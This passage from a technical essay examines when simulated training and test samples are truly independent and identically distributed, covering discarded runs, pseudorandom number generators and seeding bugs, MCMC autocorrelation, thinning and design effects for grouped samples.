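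A related method, neural likelihood estimation, learns how probable each distance is for a given angle and then combines the result with the prior. Removing the crashed runs leaves 100 steep throws, of which 20 (20%) land at 13 metres, compared with 10% of the flat throws. The method therefore gives a probability of 2/3 that the throw was steep. Deistler and colleagues say that, in general, dropping failed runs biases the estimate towards parameters that often fail. Neural posterior estimation, by contrast, can simply discard such runs, they say.

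That advice holds when the output alone determines whether a run is kept, but a time limit can make the decision depend on running time too. A steep throw stays in the air longer, so it takes more steps to simulate. If the operator stops every run that exceeds a certain number of steps, the steep throws that would have landed at 13 metres are lost and the flat ones stay. The network then learns that 13 metres means a flat throw, and its posterior lacks the second peak. The same bias arises when someone starts 1,000 runs on 1,000 processors and uses the first 500 to finish.

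The share of discarded runs limits how much discarding them can distort a test score. If a share d of all runs is missing and the model's risk on the rest is r, its risk over all runs lies between (1 − d)r and (1 − d)r + d. If one run in a thousand is missing, the two risks differ by at most 0.001. But the share can be far larger. *Effortless, Simulation-Efficient Bayesian Inference using Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) describes a problem for which earlier methods ran 50,000 simulations from the prior to obtain about 500 valid ones, so they discarded about 99% of the runs.

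Sometimes it is better to keep the failed runs. *Flexible statistical inference for mechanistic models of neural dynamics* (2017) notes that a missing measurement can be informative, since a neuron with no time to first spike did not fire. The paper's method marks the value as missing and lets the network learn a substitute for it.

A filter does not preserve the i.i.d. property if whether it keeps a run depends on other runs, such as a filter that drops the largest 1% of outputs in a batch. Methods that use earlier runs to choose later parameters also break the property. *Simulation-based inference for neutron star pulse profile modeling* (2026) draws the first round of parameters from the prior. In later rounds it rejects parameters outside a region chosen to exclude at most 0.1% of the posterior estimated by the current network. Given the results of the first round, the runs of the second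 are i.i.d. from a narrower distribution. But the pooled runs are not i.i.d., because the earlier runs determined which parameters the later ones could use.

The sbi documentation warns that dropping invalid runs can also cause one multi-round method to assign probability to regions where the simulator fails. It recommends replacing the invalid values with reasonable numbers or training in a single round.

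### Training without reusing a sample

When a simulator can generate new samples quickly, a model can train on each sample just once. *BayesFlow 2* (2026), which describes another toolbox for simulation-based inference, calls this online training. Its example runs for 50 epochs of 200 batches of 64 simulations, or 640,000 different simulations in all. Online training reduces the risk of overfitting but takes longer, because the simulator has to run at every step.

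Online training also avoids the problem that made the union bound necessary. The model at step t depends only on earlier batches, so its average loss on batch t, measured before the update, is an unbiased estimate of its risk at that step. The training curve is therefore also a test curve. When a model instead passes over a fixed set of simulations many times, the set is still i.i.d., but from the second pass on the model has already been trained on the same samples.

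In theory, reusing samples can do great harm. Stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, adjusts a model a little after each sample or small batch. For convex problems, in which every local minimum of the loss is a global one, a single pass over n samples brings the expected loss on new cases to within about 1/√n of the best possible. *Rapid Overfitting of Multi-Pass Stochastic Gradient Descent in Stochastic Convex Optimization* (2025) shows that a second pass can make that loss no better than a trivial model's. This is a worst-case result, so it does not predict typical behavior.

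Nakkiran, Neyshabur and Sedghi (2020) measured the effect earlier for image classifiers in *The Deep Bootstrap Framework*. They trained the same network in two ways for the same number of steps. In the "Real World" it saw 50,000 images 100 times each, and in the "Ideal World" it saw 5 million different images once each. No collection of real images in the style of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes, was large enough. They therefore sampled 6 million artificial images from a diffusion model, a type of image generator, and labeled them with a classifier that was 98.5% accurate. They named this dataset CIFAR-5m and kept the images not used for training as a test set.

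Both versions stopped training when the Real World network's error on its own training images fell to 1%, or after 100 passes, whichever came first. They were compared on soft error, which is 1 minus the probability a network gives to the correct label. Across 500 randomly chosen network designs, the soft errors on test images in the two worlds were often within 3 percentage points of each other, although the Ideal World network had seen 100 times as many different images. A second test used real photographs of dogs and birds, with 10,000 shown 120 times for the Real World and 155,000 shown fewer than eight times for the Ideal World. The results were again close.

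The experiment has limits. The gap between the two worlds was larger with small samples and when the training images were not randomly cropped and flipped. In a linear regression with 1,000 input variables and 20 training cases, the Ideal World did much better. Even where soft errors agreed, the loss on test images differed greatly. The images came from the diffusion model's distribution, which is close to that of CIFAR-10 but not the same. One network trained on 50,000 CIFAR-10 images misclassified 5.0% of the test images in CIFAR-10 and 9.6% of those in CIFAR-5m.

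Vyas, Morwani and colleagues (2023) found the same pattern in *Beyond Implicit Bias*, where they trained networks on CIFAR-5m, ImageNet photographs and web text. The loss with repeated data at first followed the loss with fresh data, then levelled off at a higher value that depended on the batch size. They also cite studies in which repeating even a small fraction of the training text harmed language models.

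When a simulator takes a lot of compute to run, these results suggest that reusing the training runs does little harm until the model has nearly memorised them. The final model should still be tested on fresh runs.

### Certification by fresh runs

Fresh runs can also show that a finished model rarely fails. If the frozen model has true failure probability p, the chance of seeing no failures in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n when n is large because ln 20 is about 3.

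A million runs without a failure therefore give a 95% upper limit of about 3 in a million on the probability of failure. If the true probability were higher, the chance of seeing no failures would have been below 5%. Hoeffding's inequality gives a much looser limit for the same runs, about 1,200 in a million, because it doesn't account for how little random variation rare failures produce. The teacher whose threshold made no mistakes on 738 students could put the limit at 0.4%.

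The limit depends on how the million runs came about.

- Crashed runs have to count. If 1,000 of the million runs crashed and the operator treats them as failures, the limit rises from 3 to about 1,050 in a million.
- The runs cannot be the ones used to build or repair the model. If a test reveals a failure and an engineer fixes it, the next test needs a new million runs. A developer who may test up to 20 versions, each on its own million runs, and release the first one with a clean record should divide the 5% by 20. The limit then becomes about 6 in a million.
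- The simulator's inputs must follow the distribution that the claim is about, since the limit is an average over those inputs. A model could fail every time in a situation that occurs once in 10 million runs.

A limit as small as 1 in a billion needs 3 billion clean runs, which would take one processor 95 years at one second per run. Because the runs are independent, 1,000 processors could do them in 35 days.

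### Networks trained only on artificial tables

Prior-data fitted networks learn entirely from simulated datasets. The best known, TabPFN, makes predictions from tables such as the teacher's, with one row per student and one column per attribute. It takes the whole table as input, both the rows with known results and the new rows, and predicts the missing results without the usual step of training a new model for each table.

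It learned to do this from simulated tables. *TabClustPFN* (2026) describes the procedure.

1. Draw a random structural causal model, which is a set of equations in which some columns influence others, with noise. It defines a distribution π over rows.
2. Draw the rows of a table independently from π.
3. Split the table into context rows, whose results the network sees, and query rows, whose results stay hidden.
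4. Adjust the network to give the hidden results a higher probability.
5. Start again with a new table, about 130 million times in all.

This is simulation-based inference on a larger scale, with a random π in place of the random angle. As before, the network with the lowest expected loss makes the ideal prediction under the prior. This prediction averages over every π, weighted by how well each fits the context rows.

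The tables are i.i.d. because the same program generates each one from fresh random numbers. The rows within a table are i.i.d. only given π. When π is unknown, they are dependent, like repeated tosses of a coin of unknown bias. TabPFN relies on this dependence, because without it the context rows would carry no information about the query rows.

So the number of independent samples is the number of tables. *TabMF* (2026), a method that adapts such networks to compare whole datasets, generates batches of 64 tables during training, with 5,000 to 50,000 rows in each table. Its 45,000 training steps use 2.88 million independent tables, although those tables contain tens of billions of rows. By Hoeffding's inequality, estimating a network's average error rate over simulated tables to within 0.05 requires 738 tables, whether each has ten query rows or 10,000.

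The guarantee covers new tables from the same generator, but the real tables people want to analyse do not come from it. Performance on real tables therefore has to be measured separately, and it is very good. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) presents the newest version of TabPFN, released in September, which accepts up to a million rows. A variant of it ranked first of 89 methods on TabArena, a benchmark of 51 real datasets. The standard version was 84 points ahead of Google's TabFM in Elo, a rating based on head-to-head comparisons, and took a tenth of the time. *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) reports that TabFM also learned from hundreds of millions of simulated tables.

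With results like these, the design of the generator has become a central research question, as *Mitra* (Zhang, Robinson and colleagues, 2025) argues. One weakness of these networks came from usually being trained and compared on tables whose context and query rows follow the same distribution. *Beyond IID* (2026) compared 11 models on 142 real datasets. These networks led on small tables and on tables split at random. Conventional models, tuned for each dataset, led on very large tables and when the test rows came from a group missing from the training rows, such as a new hospital.

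For version 3.5, Prior Labs changed the generator so that it also produces tables whose query rows come from a different group than the context rows. The rows of such a table are not i.i.d. even given the equations behind it, but the tables are still i.i.d. draws from the new generator. Version 3.5 ranked first overall on the *Beyond IID* benchmark. Tuned conventional networks still led on grouped data, time-ordered data and large tables, though version 3.5 matched the best methods on grouped and time-ordered tables of up to 100,000 rows. Prior Labs also doubled the network's width and changed how it encodes each cell, so the new tables probably account for only part of the improvement.

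## Do pseudorandom numbers undermine that construction?

Strictly speaking, they do, because the proof that a simulator's samples are i.i.d. assumes that every run gets fresh random inputs. Computers normally calculate these inputs with a pseudorandom number generator, an algorithm that turns one starting number, the seed, into a long sequence that looks random. Numbers computed from one seed are not independent. With a good generator and careful seeding, the difference from truly random inputs is almost always too small to notice, and for cryptographic generators there is an argument for why. Most of the known failures come from weak generators or mistakes in seeding.

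Antunes (2025), in *The influence of the random numbers quality on the results*, explains why people accept this compromise. A fixed seed lets a researcher repeat a run exactly, which is essential for finding bugs. True random numbers are also slow to produce and hard to store. Some physics simulations need up to a trillion random numbers per run, which would fill about 4 terabytes at four bytes each.

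### How a generator works

The linear congruential generator, which Derrick Lehmer proposed in 1949, is among the oldest designs. It has three constants, a, c and m, and stores one whole number, x.

1. Set x to the seed.
2. Replace x with the remainder of ax + c after division by m.
3. Divide the new x by m and give the result, a number between 0 and 1, to the simulator.
4. Go back to step 2 whenever the simulator needs another number.

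With a = 5, c = 3, m = 16 and a seed of 7, the first calculation is 5 × 7 + 3 = 38, which leaves a remainder of 6, so the simulator gets 6/16 = 0.375. The next values of x are 1, 8, 11, 10, 5, 12, 15, 14, 9, 0, 3, 2, 13, 4 and 7, and then the sequence repeats. Every value from 0 to 15 comes up equally often, as it should. But the values alternate between even and odd, so a program that tossed a coin by checking whether x is even would always get heads and tails in turn.

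Real generators of this kind use much larger constants, but large constants can also be bad. One notorious choice, RANDU, is a = 65,539, c = 0 and m = 2³¹. Because 65,539 is 2¹⁶ + 3, its square leaves the same remainder as 6 × 65,539 − 9 when divided by 2³¹. Each value is therefore six times the previous one minus nine times the one before that, up to a multiple of 2³¹. If the ball-throwing simulator takes three successive RANDU numbers for the angle, the tailwind and the measurement error, the angle and the tailwind determine the error. Plotted as points in a cube, successive triples all lie on at most 15 parallel planes. Good constants only put the planes closer together, because all linear congruential generators have this kind of structure, a result that *Reproducible AI Requires Reproducible Randomness* (Bertrand, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026) credits to George Marsaglia.

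No pseudorandom generator can remove the dependence entirely. If 738 throws use three 32-bit numbers each, independent inputs need 70,848 random bits, and all 2^70,848 possible inputs would be equally likely. A 32-bit seed can start only about 4.3 billion different sequences, so nearly all of those inputs can never occur.

### The argument from indistinguishability

This matters only if something that uses the numbers can detect the difference. *Pseudorandom Generators* (Goldreich, 2008) illustrates this with a coin that Alice tosses while Bob guesses the outcome. Once the coin is in the air, its motion determines the result, but Bob still guesses correctly only half the time unless he can measure the motion and solve the equations before the coin lands. On this view, whether a sequence counts as random depends on the observer's computing power.

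The formal version considers any program D, called a distinguisher, that reads a string of bits and outputs 0 or 1. A generator G is pseudorandom in Goldreich's sense if, for every efficient D, the difference

| Pr[D(G(s)) = 1] − Pr[D(r) = 1] |

is negligible, where s is a short random seed and r is a truly random string as long as G(s). Goldreich proves that any efficient randomised algorithm then performs as well on G's output as on true random bits. If an efficient test could notice a change in the algorithm's behavior, the algorithm and the test together would be a distinguisher, and by assumption no efficient distinguisher exists.

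We can apply this to a learner trained on simulated data. Suppose learning theory guarantees that, with truly random inputs and n training samples, the empirical risk is within 0.05 of the risk with 95% probability. We define a distinguisher as follows.

1. Take a string that is either truly random or the output of the generator.
2. Run the simulator on that string to make n training samples.
3. Train the learner on the samples and record the empirical risk of the resulting model.
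4. Estimate the model's risk on about 38,000 further runs that use truly random numbers. By Hoeffding's inequality, this estimate is within 0.01 of the risk except with probability 0.001.
5. Output 1 if the two figures differ by more than 0.06, and 0 otherwise.

On a truly random string, the program outputs 1 with a probability of at most about 5%. Suppose the learner's generalisation gap were above 0.07 in 30% of cases with pseudorandom samples. The program would then output 1 about 30% of the time on pseudorandom strings, and would distinguish them from random ones with an advantage of about 25 percentage points. This cannot happen with a generator that meets Goldreich's definition. The guarantee therefore still holds, with only a negligible increase in the failure probability, even though the samples are not independent.

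Daniely and Vardi (2021), in *From Local Pseudorandom Generators to Hardness of Learning*, use a learner as a distinguisher for the opposite purpose, to show that learning is hard. They turn a string into training examples. If the string is pseudorandom, a small neural network fits the examples, so a good learner would have a low loss, whereas the loss stays higher on a random string. An efficient learner that succeeded at this task would therefore break the generator, so none exists if the generator is secure. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) describes a partial converse from 1993, that efficient learners would exist for a certain kind of average-case problem if every candidate generator could be broken.

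The argument depends on three conditions.

- Secure generators must exist. Goldreich (2019), in *On the Impact of Cryptography on Complexity Theory*, notes that they exist if and only if one-way functions do, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert. Most of modern cryptography makes the same assumption.
- The simulator and the learner must be efficient. This is hardly a restriction in practice. If the best attack on a generator with a 128-bit seed is to guess the seed, a program that tries 2¹⁰⁰ seeds (about 10³⁰) finds the right one with a probability of about 1 in 270 million.
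- The seed must be random, and the learner must not know it. The guarantee is about a random draw of the seed, so it allows a small share of seeds to give misleading samples.

The last condition also rules out trying several seeds and keeping the best result, because that is selection from a sample, as when the teacher tried 101 thresholds. Bertrand and colleagues describe an experiment in which David Picard trained the same model many times, changing only the seed, and accuracy differed by nearly 2 percentage points in the worst case. Fixing a seed such as 42 in advance is fine in practice, since nobody chose it for its results.

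### Why this does not cover the Mersenne Twister

The Mersenne Twister, published in 1998, is the default generator in Python and, on CPUs, in the machine-learning library PyTorch. Its sequence takes 2^19,937 − 1 steps to repeat, which will never happen in practice, but the generator is not pseudorandom in Goldreich's sense.

The Mersenne Twister's internal state consists of 624 integers of 32 bits each. Each output is a reversible scrambling of one of them, so anyone who sees 624 successive outputs can reconstruct the state and predict the rest. The sequence formed by the first bit of every output is also predictable, because each bit depends only on whether the sum of certain bits among the previous 19,937 is even or odd. A standard algorithm can find this rule from about 40,000 bits.

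Statistical tests detect this. BigCrush, the most demanding battery in the widely used TestU01 collection, includes two linear complexity tests, which search for the shortest rule of this kind. Antunes (2025), in *Statistical Quality and Reproducibility of Pseudorandom Number Generators in Machine Learning technologies*, ran BigCrush on 896 sequences from each of several generators. The original Mersenne Twister and PyTorch's version failed both linear complexity tests every time. NumPy's version always failed one of them, and Antunes could not explain the difference.

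Antunes also tested two newer designs, PCG, which is NumPy's default, and Philox, which is TensorFlow's. They failed 0.32 to 0.38 tests per sequence on average, and about 30% of sequences failed at least one. These results are about what a perfect generator would give, because BigCrush makes about 160 checks and a perfect generator has a 0.002 chance of failing each one, which averages 0.32 failures per sequence. Antunes reports both of those BigCrush figures, but he presents his results as a challenge to the designers' claim that PCG and Philox pass BigCrush.

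We can construct a learning problem that exposes the Mersenne Twister's weakness. A simulator outputs one bit at a time, and a learner predicts each bit from the previous 19,937, using any rule that checks whether the sum of some chosen bits is even or odd. Every such rule would be wrong half the time on truly random bits, but one rule is always right on the Mersenne Twister's output, for both training data and new data. A realistic simulator transforms the numbers heavily before anyone sees them, and ordinary training methods are very unlikely to find such a rule, although this is a judgement about typical uses that no theorem supports. Goldreich warns that a generator that has passed some tests may still fail a new test or a new application.

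One way to make the theoretical argument apply is to generate the simulator's random numbers with a cipher such as ChaCha20 or AES in counter mode. Cryptographers believe that these ciphers meet the condition, though they are somewhat slower than ordinary generators. Philox uses ideas from ciphers, but its designers simplified it for speed, so the argument does not cover it either.

### What weak generators do to results

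For generators the argument doesn't cover, the evidence has to come from experiments. In the first of his two papers, Antunes ran four programs with each of seven generators, repeating each combination 30 times with different seeds. Three were linear congruential generators. The worst of these, RANDU, failed 125 of the tests in Crush, the battery one level below BigCrush. The middle one failed 21 Crush tests, and the best failed 5 in Crush and 7 in BigCrush. The other four generators were the Mersenne Twister, PCG, Philox and C's standard random function.

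Two of the programs were simulations. One modelled an epidemic among many interacting individuals. RANDU changed the height and timing of the first peak, while the average epidemic curves for the other six generators were nearly identical. The other simulation was CartPole, a standard exercise in which a program learns to balance a pole on a moving cart and earns one point per time step, up to 500. With RANDU, the program averaged 9.4 points, so the pole fell almost at once. It averaged about 72 points with the other two linear congruential generators and between 285 and 328 with the remaining four.

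The other two programs learned to recognise handwritten digits. In the first, written in Python, accuracy was 94.4% with RANDU and about 97.4% with the good generators. In the second, written in C++, average accuracy ranged from 79.5% to 86.7%, but results varied so much from run to run that Antunes found no significant difference between generators. Both programs used real images, so the generator affected only things like the starting weights and the order of the images.

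Antunes concludes that any generator above a certain quality is good enough for most purposes. The epidemic results support this well, but the CartPole results are harder to interpret. The best and the middle linear generators scored about the same there, although the middle one failed far more tests, and both scored about a quarter of what the Mersenne Twister did. The number of failed tests is therefore a poor guide to how much a generator distorts a particular program's results. Antunes also cites a 2011 study of simulated liquids by Click, Liu and Kaminski, in which a standard linear congruential generator made the average molecular volume up to 24% too large for methanol and up to 87% too large for a small protein-like molecule in water.

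Weak generators from the 1960s are easy to avoid. A 1992 result is more worrying because it involved R250, a generator with a good reputation that computes each number from those 103 and 250 places back. Alan Ferrenberg, David Landau and Joanna Wong simulated the Ising model, a grid of tiny magnets that each point up or down and tend to align with their neighbours. The exact average energy is known for a small grid, so they could check their answers. They used the Wolff algorithm, which flips whole clusters of aligned magnets at once and uses successive random numbers to decide whether each neighbour joins the cluster. With R250, the energy was wrong by far more than the statistical error. A much simpler linear congruential generator came closer to the exact answer.

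Bertrand and colleagues quote the 1992 paper's warning that, with some algorithms, even a high-quality generator can cause "subtle, but dramatic, systematic errors". They conclude that people need to check each generator together with the algorithm that uses it. One way to check is to repeat a study with a generator of a different design. If the results differ by more than the statistical error, at least one generator is unsuitable.

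### Workers that copy the same random state

Misusing a generator can do more damage than using a mediocre one. To save time, people often split a simulation among several worker processes. On Linux, a common way to start a worker is to fork the main program, which copies its memory, including the current state of the random number generator. Every worker then produces the same "random" numbers.

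This happened on a large scale in machine learning. PyTorch's DataLoader tool can use several workers to prepare training examples, and many people wrote their random steps with NumPy, a separate numerical library. In April 2021, Tanel Pärnamaa started a discussion of the problem on Reddit. *the quest for prng* recounts that he had analysed thousands of public projects that used PyTorch with their own datasets, and reported that the vast majority had the problem. The post itself calls the behavior a feature, not a bug. Forking is meant to copy everything, but people who wanted different random numbers for each example did not get them.

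PyTorch's release notes for version 1.9, which came out later in 2021, show the problem and the fix. Two workers each draw two random numbers in each of two passes over the data. In version 1.8.1, both workers draw 340 and 7512 in both passes, so the eight draws contain only two different numbers. The second pass repeats the first because the new workers copy the same unchanged state from the main program. In version 1.9, all eight numbers are different.

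Duplicate runs make error bounds on simulated data too tight, by an amount that is easy to calculate. Suppose eight workers make 93 test runs each, 744 in total. If all the runs are independent, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 0.05 at 95% confidence. If the workers all produce the same runs, only 93 are different, and the margin is 0.14. In certification, a million independent runs without a failure would limit the failure probability to about 3 in a million. If 64 workers all produced the same runs, the output file would still contain a million lines, but only 15,625 runs would be different, and the correct limit would be about 190 in a million.

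In PyTorch's *Source code for torch.utils.data._utils.worker*, each worker now gets a seed equal to a random base seed plus the worker's number. NumPy gets a different seed, calculated by scrambling the base seed and the worker's number together. PyTorch's *[DataLoader] Add `generate_state` for NumPy seeding* explains that the seeds differ because Python's random module and NumPy's older functions use the same algorithm and would produce identical sequences from the same seed.

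The fix reseeds only NumPy's global generator. Newer NumPy code usually creates its own generator object, and if a dataset creates one before the workers start, each worker still gets an identical copy. PyTorch's *Reproducibility* (2018) notes that users have to seed these objects separately.

### Repeated and related seeds

A second mistake is to give each run a random seed from a small range. Many programs use 32-bit seeds, of which there are about 4.3 billion. For N runs there are N(N − 1)/2 pairs, and each pair matches with probability 1/2³², so the probability of at least one repeated seed is approximately

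1 − exp(−N(N − 1) / (2 × 2³²)).

For 100,000 runs this is 69%. The same calculation shows why a room of 23 people has an even chance of a shared birthday.

Even so, repeated seeds have little effect on most results. Among 100,000 runs, the expected number of pairs that share a seed is 1.2, and replacing one run in 100,000 with a copy hardly changes an average. For a million runs, the expected number is 116, or about 0.01% of the runs. Repeated seeds matter more when the range of possible seeds is smaller, for instance when jobs take their seed from the clock in seconds and a scheduler starts hundreds of them at once.

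Simple arithmetic on seeds can also give different workers the same seed. Suppose someone launches ten jobs with base seeds 0 to 9, and each of the eight workers in a job adds its own number, from 0 to 7, to the base seed. Worker 1 of job 0 then has the same seed as worker 0 of job 1, and the 80 workers share only 17 different seeds.

Even different seeds may not be enough if the generator is weak. RANDU's first output is the seed times 65,539, divided by 2³¹, which is below 0.0031 for seeds 1 to 100. If each of 100 throws started from the next of these seeds and used the first output for its angle, all the angles would be almost the same. Sequences from different seeds can also overlap. The middle generator in Antunes's experiment, which Java's standard random class also uses, goes through a single cycle of 2⁴⁸ numbers, and a seed only picks the starting point. If 100,000 runs start at random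 points and use a million numbers each, about 35 pairs of runs will share some of their numbers.

### Independent streams

The usual remedy is to derive all seeds from a single large seed instead of choosing them one by one. NumPy's tool for this is SeedSequence, and deriving new seeds is called spawning.

1. Take one random root seed, ideally of 128 bits, from the operating system.
2. Combine the root seed with the number of the run.
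3. Scramble the combination so that changing any bit of the input changes about half of the output bits.
4. Use the result as the starting state of that run's generator.

PyTorch adapted its scrambling step from NumPy's. The step puts the worker's number and the two halves of the base seed into a pool of four 32-bit numbers, mixes every number in the pool with every other, and produces 128 bits. If the mixing works as intended, the probability that any two of 100,000 runs get the same 128-bit result is about 10⁻²⁹. Spawning also solves the problem of jobs and workers, because the job number and the worker number go in separately instead of being added together. The PyTorch developers suggest extending the method so that each library in a program receives its own spawned seed. However, the recipe that PyTorch's documentation recommends for repeatable results cuts each worker's seed to 32 bits,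 which is fine for a few workers but makes matching seeds possible across many thousands of jobs.

Philox and other counter-based generators can produce the thousandth number without first calculating the previous 999, as an ordinary generator must. They apply a fixed scrambling function to a key, which acts as the seed, and a counter, which identifies the number wanted. The simulator can use the run's number as one part of the counter and the position within the run as the other. The third number of run 57 is the scrambled form of (57, 3), an input no other run uses. For a given key, different counters always give different blocks of output, so two runs cannot overlap. No state passes from one run to the next, which also satisfies one of the conditions for i.i.d. samples and allows a crashed run to be repeated without disturbing the others.

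The same key and counter can produce different numbers in different libraries. Bertrand and colleagues started the Philox generators of several Python libraries from the same state, and PyTorch's version could not reproduce the output of the original algorithm. This makes it harder to repeat someone else's simulation exactly, but it does not make the samples within one simulation less independent. Neither spawning nor counters can improve a poor scrambling function, so the choice of generator still matters.

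## Which ways of running a simulation produce dependent samples?

Many common ways of running a simulation give samples that are not i.i.d., even with a perfect random number generator. People usually choose these methods to save computing time, and in some cases the dependent samples work better than independent ones would. Most of these methods break independence, a badly chosen starting point breaks identical distribution, and letting a learner choose its own data breaks both.

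### Successive states of one run

A simulator that moves forward through time produces dependent samples if each successive state is counted as a sample. The same is true of Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a standard way of sampling from a distribution that is too complicated to draw from directly. An MCMC program proposes a small random move from its current state, then accepts or rejects the move by a rule which ensures that the states follow the target distribution in the long run. Because the moves are small, each state is close to the one before it. After a rejected move the chain stays where it is, and *A Conceptual Introduction to Markov Chain Monte Carlo Methods* (2019) notes that such repeats are as correlated as two samples can be.

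Take a sequence in which each value is 0.99 times the last plus fresh noise. Values k steps apart have a correlation of ρₖ = 0.99^k, which is 0.99 for neighbours and still 0.37 at a distance of 100 steps. To find the variance of the average of N values, each with variance σ², we add up the covariances of all pairs. Each value pairs with itself once, and there are about 2N ordered pairs at each short distance k, so

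Var(average) ≈ (σ²/N) · (1 + 2 Σₖ ρₖ).

The factor in brackets is the integrated autocorrelation time, τ. The effective sample size is N/τ, which *Global Analysis of Nuclear Parton Distribution Functions using Markov Chain Monte Carlo* (2026) defines as the number of independent samples that would give the same precision. In the example, the correlations add up to 99, so τ is 199, and 100,000 states give the same precision as about 500 independent ones. Treating all 100,000 as independent makes the standard error 14 times too small.

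The figure of 500 applies only to estimating the sequence's average. *Scalable Monte Carlo for Bayesian Learning* (2024) defines autocorrelation for a chosen function of the state, so the equivalent number of independent samples depends on that function. If the noise is Gaussian, the squares of values k steps apart have a correlation of 0.99^(2k), and the same 100,000 states estimate the average square about as accurately as 1,000 independent ones would. When the states are used to test a model, the relevant function is the model's loss.

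An effective sample size also describes only the variance of an average. Substituting it for n in Hoeffding's inequality gives an approximation. Rigorous guarantees for dependent sequences need a condition on mixing, which is the fading of dependence between samples as they get further apart in the sequence.

### Where the run starts

Early states can also have a different distribution from later ones. Suppose the sequence settles around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, but the program starts it at 10. After t steps its expected value is 10 × 0.99^t, which is 3.7 after 100 steps and 0.1 after about 460. Burn-in means discarding these early states. It matters most for short runs, because the bad start raises the average of the first 1,000 states by about 1 but the average of 100,000 states by only 0.01, which is small next to a standard error of 0.045.

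Many short runs can produce independent samples from the wrong distribution. If 1,000 separate runs each take 100 steps from a starting value of 10, and we keep only the last state of each, the 1,000 states are i.i.d. but centred on 3.7 instead of the target mean of 0. *Analyzing MCMC Output* (2019) warns about this bias and advises running each of several chains for as long as one would run a single chain.

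Some papers disagree about when burn-in is necessary. *Convergence diagnostics for Markov chain Monte Carlo* (2019) considers it unnecessary for chains that start where the target distribution has high density. *A differentiable PCA-GPR surrogate framework for full-transient Bayesian inverse uncertainty quantification* (2026) starts its chains there but still plots every parameter to find where it stops drifting, and discards the earlier samples.

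The caution is sensible, but a chain can miss part of the distribution even when its plot looks steady. In the ball-throwing example, the distribution of angles that could explain a 13-metre throw has two peaks, one flat and one steep. A chain that starts at the flat peak and takes small steps may never reach the steep one. Its plot then looks stable and its measured autocorrelation time is short, even though half of the distribution is missing. The usual way to catch this is to start several chains from widely scattered angles.

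### Thinning

Thinning, which keeps only every m-th state, makes the remaining states more nearly independent but reduces the total information. The full example sequence has an effective sample size of 502. Keeping every 100th state leaves 1,000 states, with a correlation of 0.37 between neighbours and an effective sample size of 464. Keeping every 500th leaves 200 almost independent states, with an effective sample size of 197.

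*Statistically efficient thinning of a Markov chain sampler* (2015) quotes Link and Eaton's verdict that thinning, or keeping only every kth state of a chain, is "often unnecessary and always inefficient", but identifies an exception. If using a state takes much more compute than simulating it, using near-copies is wasteful. When advancing the chain takes 1 unit of compute and using a state takes θ units, thinning can raise the precision achieved with a fixed amount of compute by a factor of up to 1 + θ. In an example where testing a large neural network on one state takes 100 times as much compute as simulating the state, keeping every 100th state gives about 47 times the effective sample size for the same total compute.

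Rules of thumb for thinning do not carry over from one chain to another. *Benchmarking quantum simulation at scale* (2026) discards the first 1,000 states, keeps every 100th after that, and treats the kept states as independent. This is reasonable for its chain because the measured correlation between states 100 steps apart was close to zero. In the example sequence, the same procedure would leave a correlation of 0.37 between consecutive kept states.

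### Many outputs from one case

Simulators often build one object that takes a lot of computation, then produce many outputs from it with little more, such as 100 camera views of one street scene. If the program draws the scenes independently and picks the camera positions at random, every image has the same distribution. But two views of the same scene are dependent because they share its buildings, weather and light.

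Let m be the number of views per scene and r the correlation between a model's losses on two views of the same scene. The average loss over the views of one scene has a variance of (σ²/m)(1 + (m − 1)r), and averaging over independent scenes divides this by the number of scenes. Compared with the same number of independent images, the variance is larger by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)r.

This factor is the design effect, which *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces to Kish's 1965 work on surveys. With 1,000 scenes, 100 views each and r = 0.5, the design effect is 50.5, so the 100,000 images are equivalent to about 1,980 independent ones. Ten views per scene would give the equivalent of about 1,818, and adding more views could never raise the total above 2,000.

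The best number of views per scene depends on how much computing it takes to build a scene compared with rendering a view. Suppose building a scene takes as much computing as rendering 100 views, and there is enough computing in total to render 100,000 views. Rendering one view per scene gives an effective sample size of 990, and so does rendering 100 views per scene. Rendering ten views per scene, the best choice here, gives 1,653.

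Even a weak correlation within groups can greatly reduce the effective sample size when the groups are large. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) considers safety tests of AI models whose prompts come from a limited set of templates. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1 between results from the same template, the design effect is 3.4, so 10,000 prompts give about as much information as 2,900 independent ones.

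The correlation is also hard to know. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) works through an example with 600 segments of brain recordings, 20 from each person, and a correlation of 0.6. The formula gives an effective sample size of 48, but the paper describes counting the 30 people as safer. Counting independent cases also gives a rigorous bound. A model's average loss on one scene is between 0 and 1, and the scenes are independent, so Hoeffding's inequality holds with n = 1,000 scenes. The margin at 95% confidence is 0.043, whereas treating all 100,000 images as independent would give 0.004.

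Finally, r depends on what one wants to estimate. In an experiment in *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026), 1,000 rows grouped by document were as informative as about 217 independent rows for estimating the median of a score, and about 621 for estimating its 95th percentile. Here r measures how strongly rows from the same document tend to fall on the same side of the quantile being estimated. The value of r can also differ between two models tested on the same street scenes. Losses within a scene are strongly correlated for a model that fails whenever it rains, but not for one that fails at certain camera angles.

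### Pairs and tuples from one pool

Some methods, such as contrastive learning, train on combinations of data points. In contrastive learning, a network learns to give similar internal representations to items of the same class and different ones to items of different classes. Each training example is a tuple containing an anchor, another item from the anchor's class, and k items from other classes, called negatives. If simulating an item takes little compute, the simulator can generate new items for every tuple, and the tuples are i.i.d. If it takes a lot, people reuse a fixed pool of items, and any two tuples that share an item are dependent.

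The 738 students in the exam records form 271,953 pairs, which we could use, for instance, to test a model that predicts which of two students will score higher. At most 369 of these pairs are disjoint, meaning that no student appears twice. Any ordering of the students gives 369 disjoint pairs if we pair them off in order. If we take the mean loss on those pairs and average it over all orderings, we get the average loss over all pairs. Hoeffding's bound for 369 independent pairs therefore also covers the average over all pairs. The bound gives a margin of 0.07, while counting every pair as independent would give 0.003.

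*Generalization Analysis for Supervised Contrastive Representation Learning under Non-IID Settings* (Nong and Ledent, 2025) extends this idea to contrastive tuples with a two-step argument.

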